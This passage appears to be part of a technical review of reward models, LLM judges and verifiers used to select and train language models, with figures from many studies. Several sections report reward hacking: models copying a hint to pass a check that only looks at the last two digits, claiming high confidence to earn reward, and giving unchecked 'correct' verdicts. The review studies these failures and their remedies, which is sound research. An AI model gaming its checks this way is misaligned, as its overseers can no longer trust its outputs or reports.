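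The improved reward model was also better for training, though it didn't make the trained model's answers more accurate. Training on its verdicts raised Qwen3-8B's average over eight benchmarks from 53.9 to 61.7, but almost all of the gain came from tests of conversation. On the four benchmarks with checkable answers, which cover mathematics, science and programming, Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower than before training. Its score on AIME 2024, for example, fell from 77.6 to 76.5.

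### Reward for stated confidence

A reward model can also favour answers that express high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, with a prompt that explained the scale. When two copies of the same answer differed only in stated confidence, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. They also picked the better answer less often when it was labelled with low confidence and the worse answer with high confidence.

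A language model trained with such a reward model can get higher rewards by claiming high confidence in every answer. The paper's comparison of models before and after preference training is consistent with this. On a set of common-sense questions, the models' stated confidence varied widely before the training and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

The evidence for this cause is indirect, however. In the paper's main experiments, standard RLHF made Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B less well calibrated even though none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the models can't have become overconfident through rewards for high scores they were asked to give. Rewards for a confident tone might have had the same effect, but the test of the reward models varied only the score.

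Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One further trains the reward model to prefer a high number on the answer people chose and a low number on the one they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during RLHF:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.4 when it is 0.2. With the same average, an answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 0.6 when it is 0.2, so the model gets a higher reward for admitting doubt.

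Both repairs lowered calibration error. With the retrained reward model, Llama3-8B's ECE on GSM8K was 6.44 percentage points lower than with standard RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. But neither repair uses correctness labels. They train the model to be confident when people prefer its answer or the reward model scores it highly. If a wrong answer gets a high score from the reward model because it is long and well formatted, the adjusted reward reinforces the model's confidence in it.

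### Reweighting the training data

A common reply to these findings is that the faults come from the training data, so better data would fix them. There is good evidence that the faults come from the data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across several open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

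The paper also tests whether giving some training pairs more weight than others can remove the bias. It starts with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 preference pairs from a public collection called Skywork. The next step is to sample many slightly altered versions of this model and measure how their losses vary together. For a training pair $j$ and a benchmark split with loss $\phi$, the estimated effect of giving the pair more weight is

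$$\chi_j=-\text{Cov}(\phi,\;\ell_j-L)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that pair and $L$ is the average loss on all pairs. If the versions that do well on pair $j$ also tend to do well on the hard split, $\chi_j$ is negative, and more weight on that pair should lower the hard-split loss.

Wang and colleagues then solved for the weights that should make the model better on RM-Bench's hard split and worse on its easy split, and retrained it from the start. For 5.3% of the pairs the calculated weight was negative, so they trained the model to prefer the answer that had originally been rejected. Accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs, was:

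| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

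In chat, accuracy on the easy and hard splits became nearly equal, so the style bias almost disappeared. Average accuracy over the three splits also rose, from 64.5% to 68.6%. This strongly supports the view that training data causes much of the bias. Over all domains, though, the 14.2-point gain on the hard split only offset the 14.0-point loss on the easy split.

The largest loss was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a full answer is right and a refusal is wrong. The researchers traced the loss to the low weight that the reweighting had given to 2,112 training pairs in which people preferred a much longer answer to a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of these pairs undid about two-thirds of the loss and left the hard-split gain intact. Length was a useful cue on these questions, so a correction that treats it only as bias does harm.

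A simple model helps separate style bias from the ability to recognise correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer a fixed advantage $c$ and the answer with more style a bonus $b$, and the difference between their scores also includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is then $\Phi(c+b)$ on the easy split, $\Phi(c)$ on the normal split and $\Phi(c-b)$ on the hard split, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

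For mathematics before the reweighting, $c=0.27$ and $b=1.0$ fit all three figures to within two percentage points, so style had nearly four times the effect of correctness. Afterwards, $c$ was about 0.21 and $b$ about 0.56. The reweighting roughly halved the effect of style but didn't make the model any better at recognising a correct solution.

Accuracy on the normal split therefore limits what this kind of repair can achieve. If style stopped affecting the scores and nothing else changed, average accuracy would rise from 56.9% to 60.6% in mathematics and from 51.4% to 52.2% in code. The normal split also most closely resembles choosing among 64 answers from one model, because those answers usually have similar styles. On code, this reward model was barely better than chance at that task both before and after the repair.

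Larger models trained on the same data did only slightly better. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 71.2% on the normal split and 44.3% on the hard split, compared with 67.2% and 41.5% for the 2-billion-parameter version. These scores are from 2026, but Gemma 2 and the Skywork data are from 2024, so the best current reward models may do better.

A second version of the reweighting set a separate target for each domain. It raised hard-split accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, and mostly avoided the damage to safety. But it lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first version. RewardBench 2 is the main check on whether the improvement generalises, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the reweighting target and to measure the result. It isn't fully independent either, since they consulted it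 when choosing their settings.

The same weights raised hard-split accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the data alone caused the bias, the weights should have helped Llama about as much as Gemma, so how a model learns from the data seems to matter too.

SteerRM, another repair, shows a similar pattern. It suppresses internal features associated with Markdown while the reward model is running, and needs no retraining. In its best main result, it raised accuracy by 10.3 points on the hard split, lowered it by 5.5 on the easy split and barely changed it on the normal split (−0.2).

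Better data could in principle reduce bias in reward models and also improve their recognition of correct answers. Wang and colleagues describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose training data was 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, as state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias. They also cite a 2026 study by Fein and colleagues that found persistent biases in five reward models, including some from this series. A developer choosing among answers of similar style would learn more by testing how often a reward model scores correct answers above wrong ones in the same style, on problems like their own. This test requires some problems with known answers.

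## What happens when a signal is used to select or train

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to what happens when developers keep only the top-scoring answer, because a search for high scores is also a search for the scorer's mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a scorer ranks them perfectly with one exception: one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. The scorer still puts the right answer first in 99.8% of right–wrong pairs. Best-of-N succeeds if the N answers include at least one right answer and none of the deceptive ones, which has probability $0.999^N-0.499^N$:

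| Answers sampled (N) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is right | 50.0% | 93.4% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 36.8% |

Accuracy peaks at about nine answers and then falls, although the scorer's AUROC is 0.998 throughout.

Cobbe and colleagues reported such a decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Their trained verifier chose better answers as the number of candidate solutions grew, but beyond a certain number its choices got worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and found that optimising too hard against a reward model lowers true quality, which researchers call over-optimisation.

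If a scorer's errors are mild and evenly spread, selecting the answer with the highest score keeps helping as the number of answers grows, but less than the scores suggest. Suppose quality and score are both normally distributed among answers to one question, with correlation $r$. The highest of $N$ scores is on average $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_N$ is about 1.03 for four answers and 2.34 for 64. The expected quality of the answer with that score is only $r\,m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, compared with $m_N$ for the best answer. Selecting by score therefore captures a fraction $r$ of the possible gain, however many answers there are.

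### Best-of-four with an LLM judge

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this fraction for GPT-5 as a judge. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, with four answers to each from similar Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The references were stored quality scores, not correctness labels. The main measure was recovery, the judge's share of the gain from perfect selection:

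$$\text{recovery}=\frac{Q_{\text{judge}}-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}}-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here each $Q$ is the average quality of the answers chosen by the judge, at random, or perfectly.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the references over all answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

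The overall correlation is higher because, like pooled AUROC, it also reflects differences between prompts. These differences made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the references, which implies that they account for about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

Landesberg found the same gap with five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
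|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the same-prompt correlation for all six judges, as the normal model predicts. GPT-5.2's result shows that a judge can be useful for selection. Rescaling the five judges' scores to match the references raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

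Easy comparisons can make a judge look much better than it is. Including a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, but did not improve its choices among the other four. In a small trial where one model wrote all the answers to each of 24 prompts, the judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but its recovery was only 2.2%. The trial is too small to give a reliable rate, though its setup is closer to choosing among 64 answers from one model.

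Tied scores explain part of GPT-5's poor result. It used only about 20 different scores, and in 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score. When several answers tie for the top score, the choice among them is random. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.74. When GPT-5 did give two answers different scores, it ranked them correctly 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%.

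The judge could often tell the tied answers apart. Landesberg took 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally but the references had not, and asked GPT-5 to compare the two answers in each pair directly. It chose one in 97.9% of cases and was right in 78.5% of those. Across 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures.

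But direct comparison isn't a reliable fix for larger sets of answers. In a stricter test that compared every pair among four answers and counted the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Landesberg also argues that coarse scores aren't the whole problem, because rounding them to 20 levels left recovery unchanged. This is weak evidence, since the original scores already had only about 20 values.

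### Sampling until a verifier accepts

A verifier that only accepts or rejects suggests another strategy, which is to keep sampling until an answer passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this has a ceiling. Let $\pi$ be the chance that an attempt at a given question is right, $t$ the verifier's true positive rate and $n$ its true negative rate. The chance that an attempt passes is $a=\pi t+(1-\pi)(1-n)$. Attempt $k$ is the first to pass and is right with probability $(1-a)^{k-1}\pi t$. Adding these up over at most $K$ attempts gives

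$$P(\text{right answer returned})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-a)^{k-1}\pi t=\big[1-(1-a)^K\big]\,\frac{\pi t}{a}$$

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as $K$ grows. The fraction is the verifier's precision, the share of the answers it accepts that are right, which is defined the same way for an LLM judge. Precision doesn't depend on $K$, so more attempts don't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

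The ceiling differs from question to question, so extra attempts can also lower average precision. Stroebl and colleagues give values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. About 58% of the problems are easy, with 87% of attempts right, and 42% are hard, with 13% right. The tests pass every right program and 25% of wrong ones. With those values, precision is 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones, and the overall results are:

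| Maximum attempts | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned | Share of returned programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 73.4% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 71.6% |

On most easy problems, the first program passes, so later attempts go mainly to hard problems, where a passing program is usually wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, stopping after two attempts is best, even if computing is free. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best.

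The experiments gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's standard tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to decide correctness. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones, so some of them couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a comparable gap in mathematics between automatic and manual accuracy. Both generally rose with more samples, but the gap remained.

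False rejections lower the ceiling too, unless the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues observe that a proof checker's false rejections matter little, because one can keep sampling until a correct proof passes. When a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, precision depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false acceptance rate, $t/(1-n)$, so halving the first lowers precision as much as doubling the second. Either change would lower the ceiling on the hard problems above from 37% to 23%.

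The ceiling applies when a system returns an answer because it passed. A system could instead collect many passing answers and return the most common one. If 60% of them give the right number and the wrong ones are scattered, the vote will usually return the right number. Voting doesn't help on the hard problems if most passing answers share the same mistake.

### Training on an incomplete check

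When a verifier is used to choose among samples, its mistakes matter only if the samples include a wrong answer that it scores highly. Training against the verifier makes such answers more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin built a small task to show this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). A language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and its output was correct only if every digit was right. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that began wrongly but had the right last two digits, so the model could earn full reward for a wrong answer by copying the hint.

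The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40% were wrong and rejected. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint and the initial examples make the exploit unusually easy to learn, so the experiment shows that a gap this large is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

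The verifier gives both kinds of accepted answer the same reward, so it may seem odd that one displaces the other. A simple case explains how this can happen. Suppose a model can give one correct answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $1-p_G-p_H$. If gradient ascent on the reward adjusts each answer's score separately, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(1-p_G-p_H)(p_H-p_G)$$

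Training reinforces an accepted answer more when it is more common, which makes it more common still. This shift stops when the verifier accepts everything the model writes.

In a real model, answers share parameters, which can help the wrong answer even when it starts out rarer. For example, learning to get the last two digits right may strengthen copying as well as solving. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start and fell when 50% were. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. An early improvement in correctness therefore doesn't show that the verifier is safe to keep using.

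Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can be guaranteed to detect wrong answers the verifier accepted if it sees only the training record. Two versions of a task can have identical prompts and verdicts, even though some accepted answers are wrong in only one of them. The rewards are then the same in both, so training produces the same model and the same records. A monitor needs outside information about correctness to distinguish the two versions.

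Their remedy gets this information from audits, which reveal the true label of some accepted answers. Making the audited errors less likely could also make correct answers less likely, because the two share parameters. The method therefore removes from the correction any component that would speed up or slow down the growth in total acceptance:

$$u=-\lambda\left(I-\frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_{\text{audited errors}}$$

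Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward, $u$ is the correction added to it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Since $u$ does not immediately change the total probability of acceptance, any probability it removes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

Correctness on the digit task reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them was. Auditing a quarter requires far fewer labels than full supervision, but could still require a great many in a large training run. The proof behind the method also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

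Some claims can't be fully checked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that must label a program "correct" or "buggy". An input on which the program fails proves it faulty, but passing tests can't prove it correct. Suppose an unproved "correct" always earns a reward of $b$, while "buggy" earns $r$ if the accompanying counterexample works, with probability $p$. On a faulty program, a false "correct" has the higher expected reward if $b>pr$. With $b=0.8$, $r=1$ and $p=0.7$, the model earns 0.8 for the wrong verdict and an average of 0.7 for trying to find the fault.

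This comparison predicted most of the results. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the model giving the unchecked verdict in almost every case. But raising the reward for counterexamples can make models worse at recognising correct programs. With $pr/b$ at 3, two small code models accepted only 45% and 52% of them.

### Random noise and systematic errors

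Noisy rewards can still teach a model. If a verifier accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $1-n$, the difference in their expected rewards is

$$J=t-(1-n)=1-\text{false acceptance rate}-\text{false rejection rate}$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that the training signal scales with $J$, the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so both error rates weaken the signal equally. A judge that accepts 85% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.20. In the model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise mainly slows learning as long as $J$ is positive. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones, and training makes wrong answers more likely.

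*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this on programming tasks by adding random errors to the verdicts. The table gives some of the best average scores that models reached on unit tests:

| False rejection rate | 5% false acceptances | 30% false acceptances | 50% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

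Training tolerated a lot of noise, and neither kind of error was consistently worse. The paper concludes that the results don't establish a general preference between them. Each score is the best evaluation result from a run, with essentially one random seed, so a later decline wouldn't show. The score in the bottom right cell is 0.781 even though $J$ is zero there and the verdicts contain no information, so the useful range of the scale is probably much narrower than 0 to 1.

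False acceptances usually do more harm than false rejections because real verifiers make systematic errors. If a verifier always rejects right answers written as fractions, training moves the model towards decimals, which can be equally right. But training against a verifier that accepts any answer with the right last two digits moves the model towards wrong answers. A systematic false rejection does comparable harm only when it blocks every right answer the model can find.

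GRPO adds another asymmetry on hard questions. If only one of eight answers is right and the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the question has no effect on training. If all eight are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38, so training reinforces a mistake. (False rejections aren't always harmless, because a rejected right answer gets a negative advantage if another answer in its group passes.)

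The digit task shows how misleading the noise formula can be. If the model initially reproduced its mix of examples, the verifier accepted every correct answer and about 43% of wrong ones, so $J$ was 0.57. Random noise at that level would only have slowed learning, but correctness collapsed because the model could learn which wrong answers passed. The reassuring results therefore hold if the verifier favours right answers on each kind of question and the model can't learn to produce answers that the verifier misjudges.

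Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show that the average reward isn't enough to predict the outcome either. On logic problems with the same reward structure as the program task, they replaced the checker with random rewards with the same initial average. With $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four runs with the real checker recovered after an early decline and gave the right verdict on 68–85% of the problems at stake. All four runs with random rewards collapsed. The checker gave higher rewards as the model's proofs improved, while the average random reward stayed the same.

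If a verifier's error rates are known, developers can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two such corrections, both of which improved training with artificial noise and with real verifier errors. But to estimate a false acceptance rate, someone has to find out which accepted answers are wrong.

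### Confidence as a reward

A developer with no verifier can reward the model for being confident. Two common rewards average a measure of confidence over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,\qquad r_{\text{self-certainty}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

$U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution $p_t$ is from it. This divergence is the same as DeepConf's self-certainty computed over the whole vocabulary, apart from a constant. Both rewards are highest when one token has nearly all the probability at each step. A third reward is 1 for any answer that agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts.

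Several papers reported early gains from such rewards in 2025, among them *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* by Agarwal and colleagues. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the gains last by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as rewards based on the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Changing the training settings delayed the decline, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable combination.

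The majority reward can raise accuracy and then stop helping, as a small calculation shows. RLVR often includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the earlier model. If a round of training reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The majority answer becomes more likely whether it is right or wrong, so accuracy rises on questions where it is right, and the model repeats its mistakes more often on the rest.

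Experiments on single problems support this account. He et al. used an entropy reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's preference for its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, the model's most probable answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The gains can still carry over to other questions. In another test, training on problems where the most confident attempt was usually wrong led the model to solve two problems it had previously got wrong. The researchers chose those two from problems where confidence training had already led to the right answer, so the test shows that transfer is possible but not that it is common.

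Rewards also fail in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. Entropy rewards encouraged repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting got worse more slowly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), confidence rewards helped early on, but by step 100 they had cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under ordinary GRPO. Self-certainty had risen from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, but problem-solving had not improved.

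Stopping training before the collapse is difficult without the true answers, because the reward keeps rising as the model collapses. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses as an efficient way to predict how much it would gain from RLVR, and say this doesn't require true answers. But they define collapse as the point where the reward's agreement with the true answers drops below 1%, so detecting it by that definition requires those answers.

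The majority reward remained stable for 600 steps with 128 training problems or fewer, but always collapsed with 512 or more. Training on a set of 32 problems improved accuracy on other competition problems even when nearly all the majority answers in the set were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the effect of set size to updates on many problems pushing the model in a shared direction. Removing that direction prevented the collapse in one experiment, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In a full network, however, the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

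When checking is easy, a model's own verdict on its answer can be a better reward than its confidence. He et al. tested this on Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target and simple arithmetic is enough to check a solution. Rewarding Qwen3 models for solutions they judged correct raised accuracy much more than rewarding low entropy, which reflects high confidence. Agreement between these verdicts and the true answers fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered. An instruction-tuned model improved from above 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model improved with only one.

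## Whether hidden states give a better signal

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute the probabilities from which it chooses the next token. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *CLUE* that text and token probabilities are only partial views of the hidden states. Early layers stay close to the wording and late layers to the output probabilities, so a signal computed from all layers could use both.

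The argument holds for token probabilities, which can't contain information about the next token that the hidden states lack. It is weaker for text. A given model always computes the same hidden states from the same text, so a classifier that uses the hidden states can't beat an ideal classifier that uses the text, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) points out. Hidden states can still help in practice because the model has already partly interpreted the text. How much they help depends on the text classifier they are compared with.

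### How CLUE works

A reasoning model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. CLUE takes the hidden states of all $L$ layers at both markers and subtracts one set from the other, which should remove much of the question's own influence:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}}-h_{\text{start}}$$

Liang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of many older competition problems and labelled them with an automatic check. They then averaged $\Delta h$ over 10,000 right solutions and over 10,000 wrong ones. For a new chain, CLUE measures the distance to each average $V$, layer by layer:

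$$d(\Delta h,V)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert \Delta h_l-V_l\rVert$$

It accepts the chain if the average for right solutions is nearer.

Liang and colleagues call the method training-free, but it is still a classifier fitted to 20,000 labelled chains. With a single layer, comparing the two distances is the same as checking whether

$$(v_{\text{right}}-v_{\text{wrong}})\cdot \Delta h>\tfrac12\big(\lVert v_{\text{right}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_{\text{wrong}}\rVert^2\big)$$

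This is a linear probe, a weighted sum of hidden-state values with a cutoff.

CLUE ranks solutions only by their distance to the average for right solutions, so its ranking can contradict its verdicts. Suppose that average is at (2, 0) and the average for wrong solutions is at (0, 0). CLUE accepts a solution at (1.5, 4), which is slightly nearer the first average, and rejects one at (0.5, 0), which is nearer the second. But the rejected solution ranks higher, because it is 1.5 from the average for right solutions and the accepted one is 4.03 away. The ranking favours typical solutions as well as ones that look right.

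### CLUE compared with a judge

Liang and colleagues tested CLUE and GPT-4o on answers from two small reasoning models, with 64 answers to each problem. GPT-4o had no reference answer and saw only the text after the reasoning. The last column gives $J$, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

| Answers | Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | $J$ |
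|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | CLUE | 72.9% | 87.4% | 0.60 |
| | GPT-4o | 57.2% | 59.7% | 0.17 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | CLUE | 82.9% | 86.4% | 0.69 |
| | GPT-4o | 60.8% | 58.3% | 0.19 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | CLUE | 89.5% | 51.3% | 0.41 |
| | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 63.1% | 0.47 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | CLUE | 80.7% | 70.1% | 0.51 |
| | GPT-4o | 85.1% | 34.4% | 0.20 |

CLUE did much better than GPT-4o in three of the four comparisons. In the other, Polaris-4B on AIME 2024, GPT-4o rejected more wrong answers and had the higher $J$. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few of them can change these figures a lot. Showing GPT-4o the full reasoning lowered its accuracy every time.

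GPT-4o is also a weak judge to compare against. On Tan and colleagues' answer pairs, o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 24 points higher. CLUE also had thousands of labelled examples of each model's work on similar problems, while GPT-4o had none.

The rates in the table pool answers to different problems, so part of CLUE's lead may come from recognising hard problems. Polaris-4B never solved three of the AIME 2025 problems, and those three account for about 41% of its wrong answers. For Nemotron-1.5B, 11 unsolved problems account for about 56%. Liang and colleagues did not compare CLUE with a rule based on difficulty or length.

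### Choosing among 64 answers

Ranking the 64 answers to one problem is a better test, because they all share the same difficulty. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model and question set | Random answer | Majority vote | DeepConf | CLUE's top answer | Vote among CLUE's top 16 | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
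| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
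| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

A vote among CLUE's top 16 answers beat the ordinary vote in seven cases and tied in two. The largest gain was four problems, with Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024. DeepConf, which keeps the chains with the highest token confidence, solved two fewer problems than the ordinary vote with Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2025, but one more on each AIME set with DeepSeek-8B, where it tied with CLUE. Liang and colleagues conclude that hidden states help most when a model's token confidence is poorly calibrated.

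CLUE's single top answer does much worse outside mathematics. On the science questions of GPQA, it captured 11% of the possible gain over a random answer for Nemotron-1.5B and 4% for DeepSeek-8B, and it did worse than a random answer for Polaris-4B. GPQA is multiple choice, so some right answers are lucky guesses, and the reasoning behind them has no sign of correctness for a verifier to detect. Part of the drop may also be because CLUE's averages came from mathematics problems.

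Liang and colleagues also built averages from a broader set that includes physics, law and finance. CLUE judged 60.4% of Nemotron-1.5B's answers correctly, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4o. If the 1,263 and 2,737 answers they list are the right and wrong ones, marking every answer wrong would have scored 68.4%.

CLUE did little for two models trained mainly by imitating worked solutions. Ranking answers by the models' own hidden states was barely as accurate as an ordinary vote, or less accurate. Liang and colleagues suggest that models don't learn what a wrong solution is like from imitation, whereas they do from reinforcement learning. In support, they gave an imitation-trained model's answers to Nemotron-1.5B and ranked them by Nemotron's hidden states, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

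### Probes compared with simpler signals

Like a reward model, a probe trained to predict correctness can lower its loss by using anything that predicts the label, including length, format and difficulty. To find out whether the probe uses more than these three features, researchers have to compare it with a classifier trained only on them.

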